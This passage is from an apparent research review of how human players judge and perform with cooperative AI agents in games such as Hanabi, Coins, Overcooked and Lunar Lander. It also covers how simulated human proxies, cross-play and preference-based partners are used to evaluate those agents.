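Three people each reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, but 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed.

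The study found no significant difference in scores between the agents, but it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points, because scores varied widely and each person played only three games with each agent. One person's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points. Still, a difference in scores can't fully explain the preference, since some people preferred SmartBot after scoring far less with it.

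The 19 people who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7 rated Other-Play more than a standard deviation lower than the other ten did on each of teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experienced players rely on recognizing familiar situations, which doesn't work if their partner's moves fit no pattern they know. Experienced players also often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, while Other-Play's training assumes a partner who has prepared to play with strangers in the same way it has.

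### Learned agents that people liked

Since the 2021 study included only one learned agent, it couldn't show whether people dislike learned agents in general. In their 2025 study, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people. They reused Other-Play and SmartBot and added three levels of Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents to start from the literal content of hints. The others were Any-Play, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play; HolmesBot, which is rule-based; and RandomBot, which picks any legal move.

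Each person played four games with each of two unnamed agents, and the first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about winning. After each set of games, they rated the agent on several statements. The researchers added up six of these ratings to get a "teamwork rating" from 0 to 35. The six statements covered good teamwork, understanding the agent's intentions, feeling understood, trust, predictability, and how well the team would do in a future game.

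The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents, although they had learned without any human data. So people don't dislike agents just because their play is learned. They may have disliked Other-Play because it made moves that made no sense to them, such as ignoring a hint. A partner that builds on the literal meaning of hints is probably easier to follow.

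Other-Play and SmartBot got similar ratings in the 2025 study. The researchers see this as broadly consistent with their 2021 study, but in that study people clearly preferred SmartBot. The players' experience may explain the change. In 2021, the less experienced players rated the two agents about equally, and most of the 2025 players were inexperienced, since only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

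### Forecasting which partners people will like

Siu and colleagues tested whether designers could predict people's ratings without recruiting any people. They measured each agent in games with other programs, then compared these measurements with the teamwork ratings. The table shows the correlations for some of the measures, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
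|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with different kinds of agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Coordination between consecutive moves | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The researchers measured variety by the entropy of an agent's moves,

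H = −Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is how often the agent makes move *x*. An agent that always made the same move would have an entropy of 0, and one that made all 20 possible moves equally often would have log 20, or about 3.0. The agents ranged from 2.56 for HolmesBot to 2.91 for RandomBot. People tended to prefer agents with more varied moves, but RandomBot had the most varied moves of all and the lowest rating. Variety may therefore be a sign of richer strategy in competent agents, not something people value in itself.

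Coordination here means how much knowing one player's move helps predict the partner's next move. The researchers expected people to prefer moderate coordination, because an agent that reacts strongly to the latest move may neglect plans that take several turns. They therefore fitted an upside-down parabola to the ratings instead of a straight line, and the ratings followed this pattern.

Agents' cross-play scores with other kinds of agents did not predict how well they would do with people. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best averages with other programs, but people rated them poorly, and they scored lower with people than the Off-Belief agents did. This may be because the other programs were unlike people. Many had been trained by reinforcement learning, and several used methods closely related to Other-Play's. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different selection of programs could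 have produced a stronger or weaker correlation.

The measures that did predict ratings should also be interpreted with caution. The study collected hundreds of ratings, but each measure taken in games between programs has only one value per agent. Without RandomBot there are seven agents, and three of those are versions of Off-Belief Learning. Anything those three have in common will correlate with high ratings, whether or not people care about it.

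The table doesn't show that the score with people matters less than the variety of moves. The researchers correlated each person's score with that person's rating, and scores from a few games of Hanabi depend heavily on luck. The measures from games between programs are averages over many games, which removes most of the luck. An agent's average score with people might predict its average rating much better than the table's correlation of 0.20 suggests. The Off-Belief agents, for example, had both higher scores with people and higher ratings than Other-Play and Any-Play.

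Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. But apart from RandomBot, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Over the range they observed, the difference would be at most 4.5 points.

Players also gave more direct evidence that such mistakes bother them. They had a button for marking a partner's last move as questionable, and the researchers deliberately gave no examples of what that meant. In 43% of the cases where people pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the cases where they pressed it after a discard, the agent should have known that the card was playable. Both mistakes are rare, so people seem to notice them readily. However,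 most of the clicks were about other moves, perhaps including some good ones that people didn't understand.

### Warmth and competence in a mixed-motive game

In Hanabi, both players want the same thing, so a disliked partner is at worst incompetent or confusing. In a mixed-motive game, a partner can also be selfish. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied how this affects people's opinions of their partners. Psychologists have found that people quickly judge others on warmth (roughly, whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can achieve what they want).

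Their game, Coins, takes place in a small room where coins appear, each in the color of one of the two players. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Each player gains by taking every coin, but together they do best if each takes only their own color.

The researchers trained selfish agents, which cared only about their own points, and prosocial agents, which gave equal weight to the other player's. They then made a clumsy version of each by replacing about half of its chosen moves. In the first of three studies, 101 people played twelve one-minute games against these four agents. After each game, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every two games they said which of the two they preferred.

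People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the clumsy ones. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one. So people do not always prefer a more skilled partner. One of the Diplomacy experts implied the same by saying they would love to play with the weak agent DORA.

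This preference could reflect how many points people scored with each agent. Suppose a steady selfish agent takes six of a person's coins in a minute and a clumsy one takes three. The person loses 12 points with the steady agent and 6 with the clumsy one, so they have reason to prefer the second whatever they think of its intentions. McKee and colleagues therefore tested whether ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences even after accounting for score, and found that they did. A second study tested the same relationship with 99 people and payoffs that never fell below zero.

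The third study measured a choice instead of a stated preference. Each of 301 people played one game with a single agent, rated the agent, and then chose whether to play another game with it or play alone. Their ratings predicted this choice better than their scores did. The choice is stronger evidence than a stated preference because it determines what the person does next and is less likely to be an attempt to please the researchers. However, people chose soon after rating the agent, which may have encouraged them to be consistent with their ratings.

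None of the Hanabi studies gave people this choice, so we don't know whether the players who scored twice as much with Other-Play as with SmartBot would have given up the extra points to change partners.

### Scales for comparing people and machines

Siu et al. and McKee et al. asked different questions, so their ratings are hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers two standard questionnaires, with versions for human and artificial partners that differ only in how they refer to the partner. People answer each item from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

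People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate a partner's abilities in a single interaction. Its items come from a theory of what makes someone a good partner in joint activities, which includes making one's intentions clear, being dependable, and responding to guidance. One item is about whether the person could predict how the partner would react in different situations. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items in three groups, which cover whether the two were a team, what the person contributed, and what the partner contributed.

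The researchers tested the scales in three studies with 409 people. In one, 94 students played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learning agent, and rated each partner. In another, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot that differed in how well they served the user's goal. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner using only the cooperativity scale.

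The researchers checked whether the items in each scale belong together, whether answers are consistent, and whether the scales correlate with related ratings. They dropped one of the 15 cooperativity items, about whether the partner noticed differences in approach, because it fitted poorly with the rest and people were unsure how to answer it. Answers to the remaining 14 were very consistent. Cooperativity correlated strongly with perceived competence (0.74 on average), as the researchers expected, but its correlations with warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53) were stronger than they expected. They note that people filled in all the questionnaires in one session, which may have made the answers more alike.

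The table shows some of the average ratings from the Hanabi study.

| Rating, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity overall | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictable in different situations | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Able to detect difficulties | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
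| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Both scales clearly separated the reinforcement learning agent from the other two partners, but this was an easy test. That agent had learned Hanabi by playing with the rule-based one, and Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most agents trained this way play well only with partners they met in training. The agent's low ratings may largely reflect bad games. The researchers who tested the scales left comparing ratings with performance to future work, so we can't tell how much the ratings add to what the game score already shows.

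The difference between the human partner and the rule-based agent was small on the cooperativity scale (p = .021) and not significant on the teaming scale. The procedure may also account for part of the difference. Players learned whether their partner had been a person or a program before they filled in the ratings, and they may have given a person more credit for the same moves. This can't explain the gap between the two agents, since players knew that both were programs.

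People rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners, and their answers to the three questions about it were inconsistent with one another. The researchers suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whatever happens, especially in a game that forces them to cooperate. A rating of the partnership can therefore fail to show that one side thinks it did all the work.

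### Ratings of predictability and human-likeness

The reinforcement learning agent's low rating for predictability is some evidence that people couldn't foresee its moves, but none of these studies asked anyone to predict a move. In 2021, Siu and colleagues used reliability as their measure of predictability, although the two can differ. For example, an agent that ignores every hint is unreliable but becomes predictable after a few turns.

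People also give their ratings after seeing how the game went, so the score can influence their answers. In the 2021 study, ratings of how well the team was playing rose only weakly with the score (r = 0.28), and ratings of how badly the agent was playing were not significantly correlated with it. To separate out the score's influence, researchers could compare ratings only among games with similar scores, or ask for ratings partway through, before players know the result.

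Ratings of predictability also depend on the rater's experience. Experienced Hanabi players expect a hint to carry a second meaning and may be baffled by a partner that takes it literally, while beginners may notice nothing odd. An average across both groups does not reflect either group's view, and it changes with the share of experts in the sample.

People can also find an agent predictable or human-like without rating it better in other ways. On average, players found the rule-based agent exactly as predictable as a person, but they rated the person higher on nearly everything else. Siu and colleagues mention an earlier Hanabi study in which people mistook a rule-based agent called Implicature AI for a person more often, but the other survey questions produced no significant results.

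An agent that seems human may not make the moves people would make. The Diplomacy experts judged human-likeness by reading whole games, not by comparing moves in the same positions. The human clones built for Hanabi would allow a better test, because researchers know how often their moves match people's. If people couldn't tell a clone from an agent that matches far fewer human moves, their impressions would be a poor guide to human-likeness. Siu and colleagues couldn't include the clones or piKL3 in their 2025 study because the developers hadn't released them, so none of its 241 players had a partner trained on human games.

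## Simulated partners in place of people

Designers test many versions of an agent before they finish it, and they can't recruit people for each one. Tests with people also produce few games. When Hu and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with a self-play agent, each agent played only 20 games of Hanabi with people. Most researchers therefore test mainly with simulated partners.

### What each substitute assumes

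Testing an agent with a human proxy assumes that the proxy, a model built from recorded human play, will react as a person would even when the agent plays unlike anyone in the recordings.

A held-out set is a group of agents that the tested agent never met in training. Testing with one assumes that an agent that can cope with many different programs can also cope with people. The 2019 proposal to make Hanabi a benchmark for AI describes a test in which the tested agent takes one seat and copies of a single held-out agent fill the others, so a bad score can't come from two different held-out agents misunderstanding each other. Each held-out team plays at least 1,000 games with the tested agent, whose memory is erased after each game. Researchers also report how the held-out agents score with their own copies, as a baseline, and with one another, to show how varied the set is. The proposal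 calls for diverse strategies but doesn't specify the agents, so the result depends on which ones researchers choose.

Cross-play pairs separately trained copies of an agent, so it needs no other agents. It tests whether a training method leads to the same conventions every time, but not whether people share them. If every training run taught drivers to keep left, cross-play would succeed, but the drivers would still crash in a country where people keep right.

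Papers don't always make clear whether an agent's partners were people or simulated substitutes. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, for instance, puts tests with human proxies under the heading "human–AI evaluation", although no people take part in them.

### Building a stand-in for a Hanabi player

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, from 2025, provides shared proxies for human players in two- and three-player Hanabi, since earlier clones of Hanabi players had stayed private. Its researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. These players follow the H-Group conventions, a documented set of strategies that people learn and combine.

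The researchers first trained clones with a memory of the game so far, two for each number of players. When the clones played with their own copies, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%. The lowest score in the recordings is 1, so the clones were never trained on a game in which a team lost all its lives. One mistake can put a clone in a position that good players rarely reach, where it is more likely to make another.

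To make the clones more reliable, the researchers trained them further through self-play while keeping them close to their original play. This training minimizes

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(π<sub>clone</sub> ‖ π<sub>proxy</sub>),

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the team scores more, and λ is between 0.1 and 0.3.

The penalty resembles the one in piKL, but with the two policies in the opposite order. As a result, it does more to keep the proxy making the moves people make than to stop it from making moves they don't. Suppose the clone chooses move A 80% of the time and move B 20%. A proxy that cuts B to 1% incurs a penalty of 0.43. A proxy that spends 10% of its time on a move the clone never makes, and otherwise keeps A and B in proportion, incurs only 0.11.

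When the researchers trained the clones without the penalty, the clones quickly stopped playing like people. One three-player clone's average score fell from 7.2 to 4.0 points with its own copies and from 18.9 to 6.9 with two proxies. The researchers note that self-play scores didn't collapse this way under some other training settings.

The finished proxies average about 23 points in two-player games and 21 in three-player games, and they score zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. The researchers checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people:

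- They paired the proxies with the original clones. Most games went well, but some failed completely.
- They tested how well the proxies predict moves in human games left out of training. In two-player games, the proxies' top choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. In three-player games, the proxies matched about 44% and the clones 51%.
- They compared general habits. In two-player games, for example, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the proxies on 45% and 48%.

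The first check is partly circular, because training had kept the proxies close to these clones. The third compares only averages, not individual moves. The second is more informative and shows that the proxies gave up some human-likeness to become reliable, but it covers only positions that arose between people who share conventions. None of the checks shows how a person would respond to a hint that no H-Group player would give. The researchers acknowledge that the ultimate test is to have people play with the proxies.

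The proxies also represent only one kind of player. The people in the recordings averaged about 23 points, while the beginners in Hu and colleagues' 2022 study averaged 9 with expert partners. So an agent that does well with the proxies may still confuse beginners.

### Limited data and hidden partners

The researchers released only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They wanted to encourage methods that need little human data, because large collections of it may not exist for many real applications. They also run the proxies on their own server instead of publishing them, because developers with a copy could tailor an agent to the proxies' quirks. To take part, a team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The team can then also test how well its agent predicts human moves in games that remain hidden.

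The table shows the first results. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on human moves in two-player games, where lower is better.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 | 3.52 |
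| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by the proxies' method | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 | 5.00 |
| The proxies with each other | Full collection | 22.8 | 20.9 | 0.54 |

In two-player games, Off-Belief Learning outperformed every agent trained on the released human games, although it used no human data. The researchers conclude that current methods can't make good use of a small set of human games. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the off-belief agent was a finished model from an earlier project, while the researchers trained the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents themselves, once each.

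The clone trained on the released games predicted people better than any other agent limited to those games, but it scored lowest. The best response to such a clone came second in two-player games, although its top choice matched people's moves only about 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clone. A high score with human proxies is therefore not evidence that an agent is human-like.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without any Hanabi training. With a description of the H-Group conventions in its prompt, it averaged 9.9 points in two-player games and 14.6 in three-player games. Its three-player score was the highest among agents without access to the full collection, but it beat the improved clone by only 0.6 points and played only 100 games instead of 1,000.

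### How clones mislead

Further training made the Hanabi proxies much less likely to fail in unfamiliar positions. But they practiced recovering from mistakes only with copies of themselves, so they may still react to an unfamiliar partner quite differently from how a person would.

Proxies also don't learn from one game to the next. The challenge's researchers say their proxies remember the current game and can take a partner's unexpected moves into account. But the recordings contain only games between people who follow the same family of conventions, so the proxies had little chance to learn how people adjust to a partner who doesn't follow them. A person who sees the same hint misunderstood twice will probably stop using it. Proxies may therefore underrate agents whose habits are odd but easy to learn.

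An agent that trained with one clone can also exploit another. Suppose two clones, each trained on a different half of the recordings, freeze whenever their partner stands beside the plates holding an onion. An agent that trains with one of them learns to avoid that spot. This raises its score with the other clone too, but not with people, who don't freeze. Splitting the recordings, as Carroll and colleagues did, doesn't remove flaws that both clones share.

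For this reason, Liang and colleagues chose not to use a human proxy to judge agents that trained with clones. In their appendix, the human-adaptive version of GAMMA did no better than the clone-trained agent when paired with the proxy in Counter Circuit, even though it did far better with people. Held-out self-play agents predicted the human result better than the proxy did, because the human-adaptive agent also outperformed the clone-trained agent with them.

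Liang and colleagues attribute the results with the proxy to exploitation, but they didn't test this directly. The proxy was trained on few recordings and may simply have been unlike most of the 80 people in the study.

### Partners with preferences

Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to avoid these problems without using human data. They argue that clones vary too little, and that held-out self-play agents often resemble the tested agent's training partners. When they trained populations by one method but varied the random starting points, settings and network designs, the agents still learned similar behavior. In cross-play between finished agents, an agent may also meet partners from its own training, and removing those partners gives each agent a different test.

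ZSC-Eval instead creates partners with particular likes and dislikes:

1. A program draws a random set of preferences *w* and gives the partner the reward r<sub>w</sub> = r + w · φ. Here r is the normal game reward and φ records events such as picking up a plate. A cook with a weight of −20 on picking up plates avoids them, while one with a weight of 10 seeks them out. At most three preferences apply at once, and the game reward gives the partner a reason to cooperate.
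2. The partner trains with a teammate that receives only the game reward. The teammate becomes an approximate best response to the partner. The program discards partners that never manage to deliver a soup with their teammate.
3. From up to 194 candidates, the program selects a set whose best responses differ as much as possible. It also adds less-trained versions of the chosen partners, so that their skill varies.

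The program compares best responses because partners who behave differently may need the same kind of help. A cook who never carries onions and one who always tries to serve both need a teammate who brings onions, so testing an agent with both would largely measure the same skill twice. The program counts events in each best response's games to get a vector θ<sub>i</sub>, and builds a matrix with entries K<sub>ij</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> · θ<sub>j</sub>. It then looks for a set of partners that makes the determinant of this matrix large. If two best responses have identical counts, the determinant is zero.

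To test whether these partners produce the same ranking of agents as human partners do, Wang and colleagues had 145 people play 400-step games with seven agents in two kitchens. They published rankings for five of the agents: self-play, FCP, MEP, COLE and HSP. COLE keeps adding training partners that address failures to cooperate, and HSP trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences.

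They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. In Counter Circuit, for example, people scored highest with HSP and third-highest with MEP, while the human proxy reversed the two. The other ranks matched, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

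Self-play ranked last with every substitute, as it did in the games with people. This makes each substitute look better at predicting results with people, so the last two columns below show the correlations without self-play.

| Substitute | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, no self-play | Counter Circuit, no self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
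| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval did no better than the human proxy in Coordination Ring but clearly better in Counter Circuit. Evaluation with self-play partners correctly ranked the self-play agent last, but it put the other four agents in nearly reverse order in Counter Circuit.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for ZSC-Eval. With four agents, swapping two adjacent agents in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and the comparison doesn't show how certain the ranks are. HSP may also have had an advantage, because its training partners come from nearly the same procedure as ZSC-Eval's test partners. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP second, but HSP came third with people. The method also depends on designers listing the events that matter, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that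 such a list may not fully represent real partners.

### Other comparisons with people

A few other studies allow a similar comparison. In Overcooked, the clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent with both Carroll and colleagues' proxy and real people, though its lead was larger with the proxy. Liang and colleagues' proxy correctly predicted that GAMMA would help with each of three simulated populations. None of the agents in that second comparison had trained with a clone, so they could not have learned a clone's flaws.

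In Hanabi, level 4 of Off-Belief Learning did better than Other-Play with both an earlier human clone and the challenge's proxies. People in Siu and colleagues' study also did better with the off-belief agents, although Other-Play had done better with a mixed group of programs. Proxies can still greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people. BR-BC, for example, scored over 6 points less with people than with the clone it had trained with.

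Cross-play can rank agents correctly but get the size of the gap between them wrong. Other-Play's lead over a self-play agent, for example, was far larger with people than in cross-play. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues' pool of programs ranked Diplodocus, BRBot and DORA in the same order as the tournament with people, but with a much larger gap between the first two.

In these examples, tests with substitutes usually identify very poor partners but rank good ones less reliably. They seem most misleading when the substitutes resemble the partners one of the agents trained with. But the evidence is thin, because each study compares only a few agents and most of the researchers had developed one of the agents or the test.

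### A planned test with 100 people

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a study designed to test whether cross-play rankings hold with people. The study uses Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

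The researchers also propose another kind of simulated partner, trained by reinforcement learning but with some human limits. It reacts after about 140 to 190 milliseconds, needs a short pause between actions and can't see small changes in speed or tilt. In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone. On 15 of 22 measures, such as how long a key was held down, the constrained partners played more like these people than unconstrained agents did. But the constrained partners still differed from people about 3.5 times as much as two halves of the human group differed from each other.

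Simmons and colleagues trained one type of agent with these partners and three other types using joint training similar to self-play, population-based training and FCP. They tested all four in 96,000 simulated games with unfamiliar partners. The jointly trained agents averaged 228 points, and the other three types averaged between 244 and 252.

In the planned study, each of 100 people plays 20 rounds alone, 20 with each type of agent in random order, and 20 more alone. The researchers will use ten separately trained agents of each type, so that one lucky training run can't decide the result. They will analyze the scores with the model

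y<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j,k</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>,

where y<sub>ij</sub> is person *i*'s average score with agent type *j*. The term β<sub>j</sub> is the effect of the agent type, u<sub>i</sub> is the person's general level, v<sub>j,k</sub> is the effect of the particular agent they met, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the remaining variation.

The model estimates each person's general level from their four scores with agents, not from their solo rounds. The solo scores can still show whether people do better with an agent than alone, and comparing the early and late rounds can show how much they improved with practice. But the solo score may be easy to beat, because people in the pilot averaged only 77 points alone, and in the paired games a skilled agent takes over half of the controls.

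Simmons and colleagues had not yet run the study when they published this plan. The study may be a limited test of cross-play because the three leading types of agent score almost the same in the simulated games. If people also score about equally with those three, the result will agree with cross-play but provide little evidence of how well cross-play ranks good partners.

The choice of simulated partner may be easier to test. When scored only with the constrained partners, the agents trained for such partners led the FCP agents by 21 points and the jointly trained agents by 30. Similar gaps in play with people would be evidence that scores with partners that have human limits predict human results better than an average over all kinds of simulated partners.

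## Who depends on whom and who adapts during play

Researchers can look through the record of each player's actions at each step for signs of which player did the work and which one adjusted to the other. The final score doesn't show either, whether the agent plays with a person or a simulated stand-in.

### When one player's action enables the other's

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure how much two players rely on each other's actions. They describe each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before a player can take it, and by its effects. For example, a cook can pick up an onion from a counter only if there is one on it, and putting an onion there has this effect. Two actions by different players form an interdependence if

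add(a<sub>j</sub>) ⊆ pre(a<sub>i</sub>),

where add(a<sub>j</sub>) is the set of facts that the giver's earlier action makes true, and pre(a<sub>i</sub>) is the set of facts that the receiver's later action requires.

An interdependence is constructive if the object contributes to a soup that the team serves, the giver doesn't get the object back unchanged, and the receiver hasn't held it in the same state before. The table applies these rules to a short invented sequence in Counter Circuit.

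| What happens | How it counts |
|---|---|
| The agent puts an onion on the counter. The person picks it up and cooks it, and the team serves the soup. | One constructive interdependence |
| The person puts down a second onion. The agent picks it up and puts it back, and the person takes it again. | Two interdependencies, neither constructive, because the onion went in a circle |
| The person puts down a plate. The agent takes it, but the game ends before anyone uses it. | One interdependence, not constructive |
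| The person puts down a third onion. The agent walks past it and fetches one from the dispenser. | No interdependence, but one attempt that the agent didn't take up |

The pair has four interdependencies, one of which is constructive. If either cook then made and served a soup alone, the score would rise by 20 points, but both counts would stay the same.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play one-minute games with four types of agent, all trained with varied partner populations. The kitchens were Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything. The table shows averages per game. Its "per soup" columns divide the number of constructive interdependencies by the number of soups, each worth 20 points.

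| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Per soup | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

In Counter Circuit, people and agents handed over less than one useful item per soup, so they mostly cooked separately. Score and constructive interdependence were only weakly correlated in that kitchen (r = 0.19), but strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a good sign of cooperation only in kitchens that require cooperation.

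The "per soup" figures suggest that the layout explains the strong correlation. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a plate have to cross the counter for every soup, which makes four interdependencies however well the pair works together. The measure is therefore almost proportional to the score, and is a poor indicator of how well the two cooperated. It is more informative in Counter Circuit, where the players can choose whether to rely on each other.

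COLE is the clearest case of an agent scoring well with little interdependence. HSP and FCP scored lower with people in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination, so they did not do well by working alone.

### Offers that agents ignored

Biswas and colleagues also counted how often people put down something the agent could have used, and how often the agent failed to take it. Agents ignored between 70% (COLE) and 98% (FCP) of these attempted handoffs in Counter Circuit, and between 37% and 41% in Forced Coordination.

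Some of these "attempts" were probably not meant as handovers, since a person may put down an onion just to free their hands. The rate in Forced Coordination gives a rough idea of how many items go unused even when the cooks depend on each other. The rates in Counter Circuit are about twice as high, so the agents there probably ignored many real offers. Since FCP agents took almost nothing that people offered, most of their few handovers presumably went from the agent to the person, who noticed and used what the agent had put down.

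The researchers also paired the agents with a program that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. COLE ignored 89% of its offers. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored zero, even though one cook can make soup alone in that kitchen. An agent that ignores its partner can therefore still depend on the partner behaving in a familiar way.

However, pairs with low interdependence can still work well together, because the measure doesn't count dividing the kitchen or keeping out of each other's way. With a bonus for constructive interdependence added to the training reward, FCP, MEP and HSP agents handed over more items, but their task scores stayed about the same. These early results come from training without people, but they suggest that more handovers don't automatically make a team more productive.

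People's impressions were more favorable than the counts. After games in Counter Circuit, they rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" 3.33 out of 5 on average. Biswas and colleagues report that this is significantly above the neutral 3 (p = .003), but their test treats 169 ratings as independent even though each person gave several. At most, people found the agents slightly responsive.

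### Collisions, ratings and score

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* looks at how often players get in each other's way. Its training method penalizes simulated partners for coming close to certain situations, such as a cook standing in a particular part of the kitchen. The partners then have to find other ways to make soup, and the agent learns to work with them. The method gradually stops penalizing situations the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because the agent would learn little from a partner that never picks one up.

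Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven types of agent in each of five kitchens. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in every kitchen. Averaged over the kitchens, it also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest rating for "coordination fluency".

The state-blocking study calls both collisions and fluency behavioral metrics, but only collisions come from the record of play. Fluency is the person's agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". Like other ratings that people give after a game, it may partly reflect the score.

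Collisions per delivery also depends on the score, because it is the number of blocked moves divided by the number of deliveries. A team that collides six times has a rate of 3 if it delivers two soups and 1.5 if it delivers four, even though its members avoided each other no better in the second case. Reporting collisions per minute as well would separate how often teammates collide from how many soups they deliver.

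The same agent came first on all three measures, but this doesn't show that avoiding collisions caused its higher score. The study compares agents on each measure separately. The researchers could examine how the measures are related by checking whether people who collided less with a given agent also scored more with it.

The researchers also counted handovers in the games with people. The state-blocking agent received 2.2 items per game and the self-play agent 0.6. These counts seem to cover only the agent's own actions, since two players together can't receive more items than they pass, and the state-blocking agent passed only 1.4. The researchers credit their agent with more passing as well as more receiving, but FCP and GAMMA agents passed about as often, so it stands out only for receiving, where MEP comes close with 1.9. The averages include Forced Coordination, where the agent has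 to accept items, so they don't show how often it accepted an offer it could have ignored.

In one example from Counter Circuit, a person passes an ingredient across the counter. The self-play agent collides with the person and carries on alone, while the state-blocking agent takes the ingredient and completes the delivery. This kind of response was rare in Biswas and colleagues' study, but one example doesn't show how often it happens.

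### Following the same pair over many games

A person's habits can change over several games even if the agent's don't. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had each person play 20 games of Overcooked in the Cramped Room layout with one partner throughout. Of these people, 23 played with a self-play agent that had stopped learning, and the other 36 played with each other in 18 pairs.

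Human pairs improved steadily, while the scores of people playing with the agent stayed about the same. Yet the people playing with the agent delivered a growing share of the soups themselves. Since the agent's policy was fixed, this change must have started with the people, even though it didn't show in their scores.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people kept learning but the agent's skill hid it, because the agent could do most of the work alone. If a person takes over a delivery that the agent would have made anyway, the score doesn't change. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people learned to keep out of a self-play agent's way in a shared kitchen, and they may likewise have gained little by doing so.

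The payment may also have encouraged people to deliver, because they received a bonus of three cents per dish delivered and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. Because nobody switched to another agent, we can't tell whether people adapted to this particular cook or became more confident at serving soup. The human pairs came from a separate recruitment round, so the comparison with them is less reliable than the change over time within each group.

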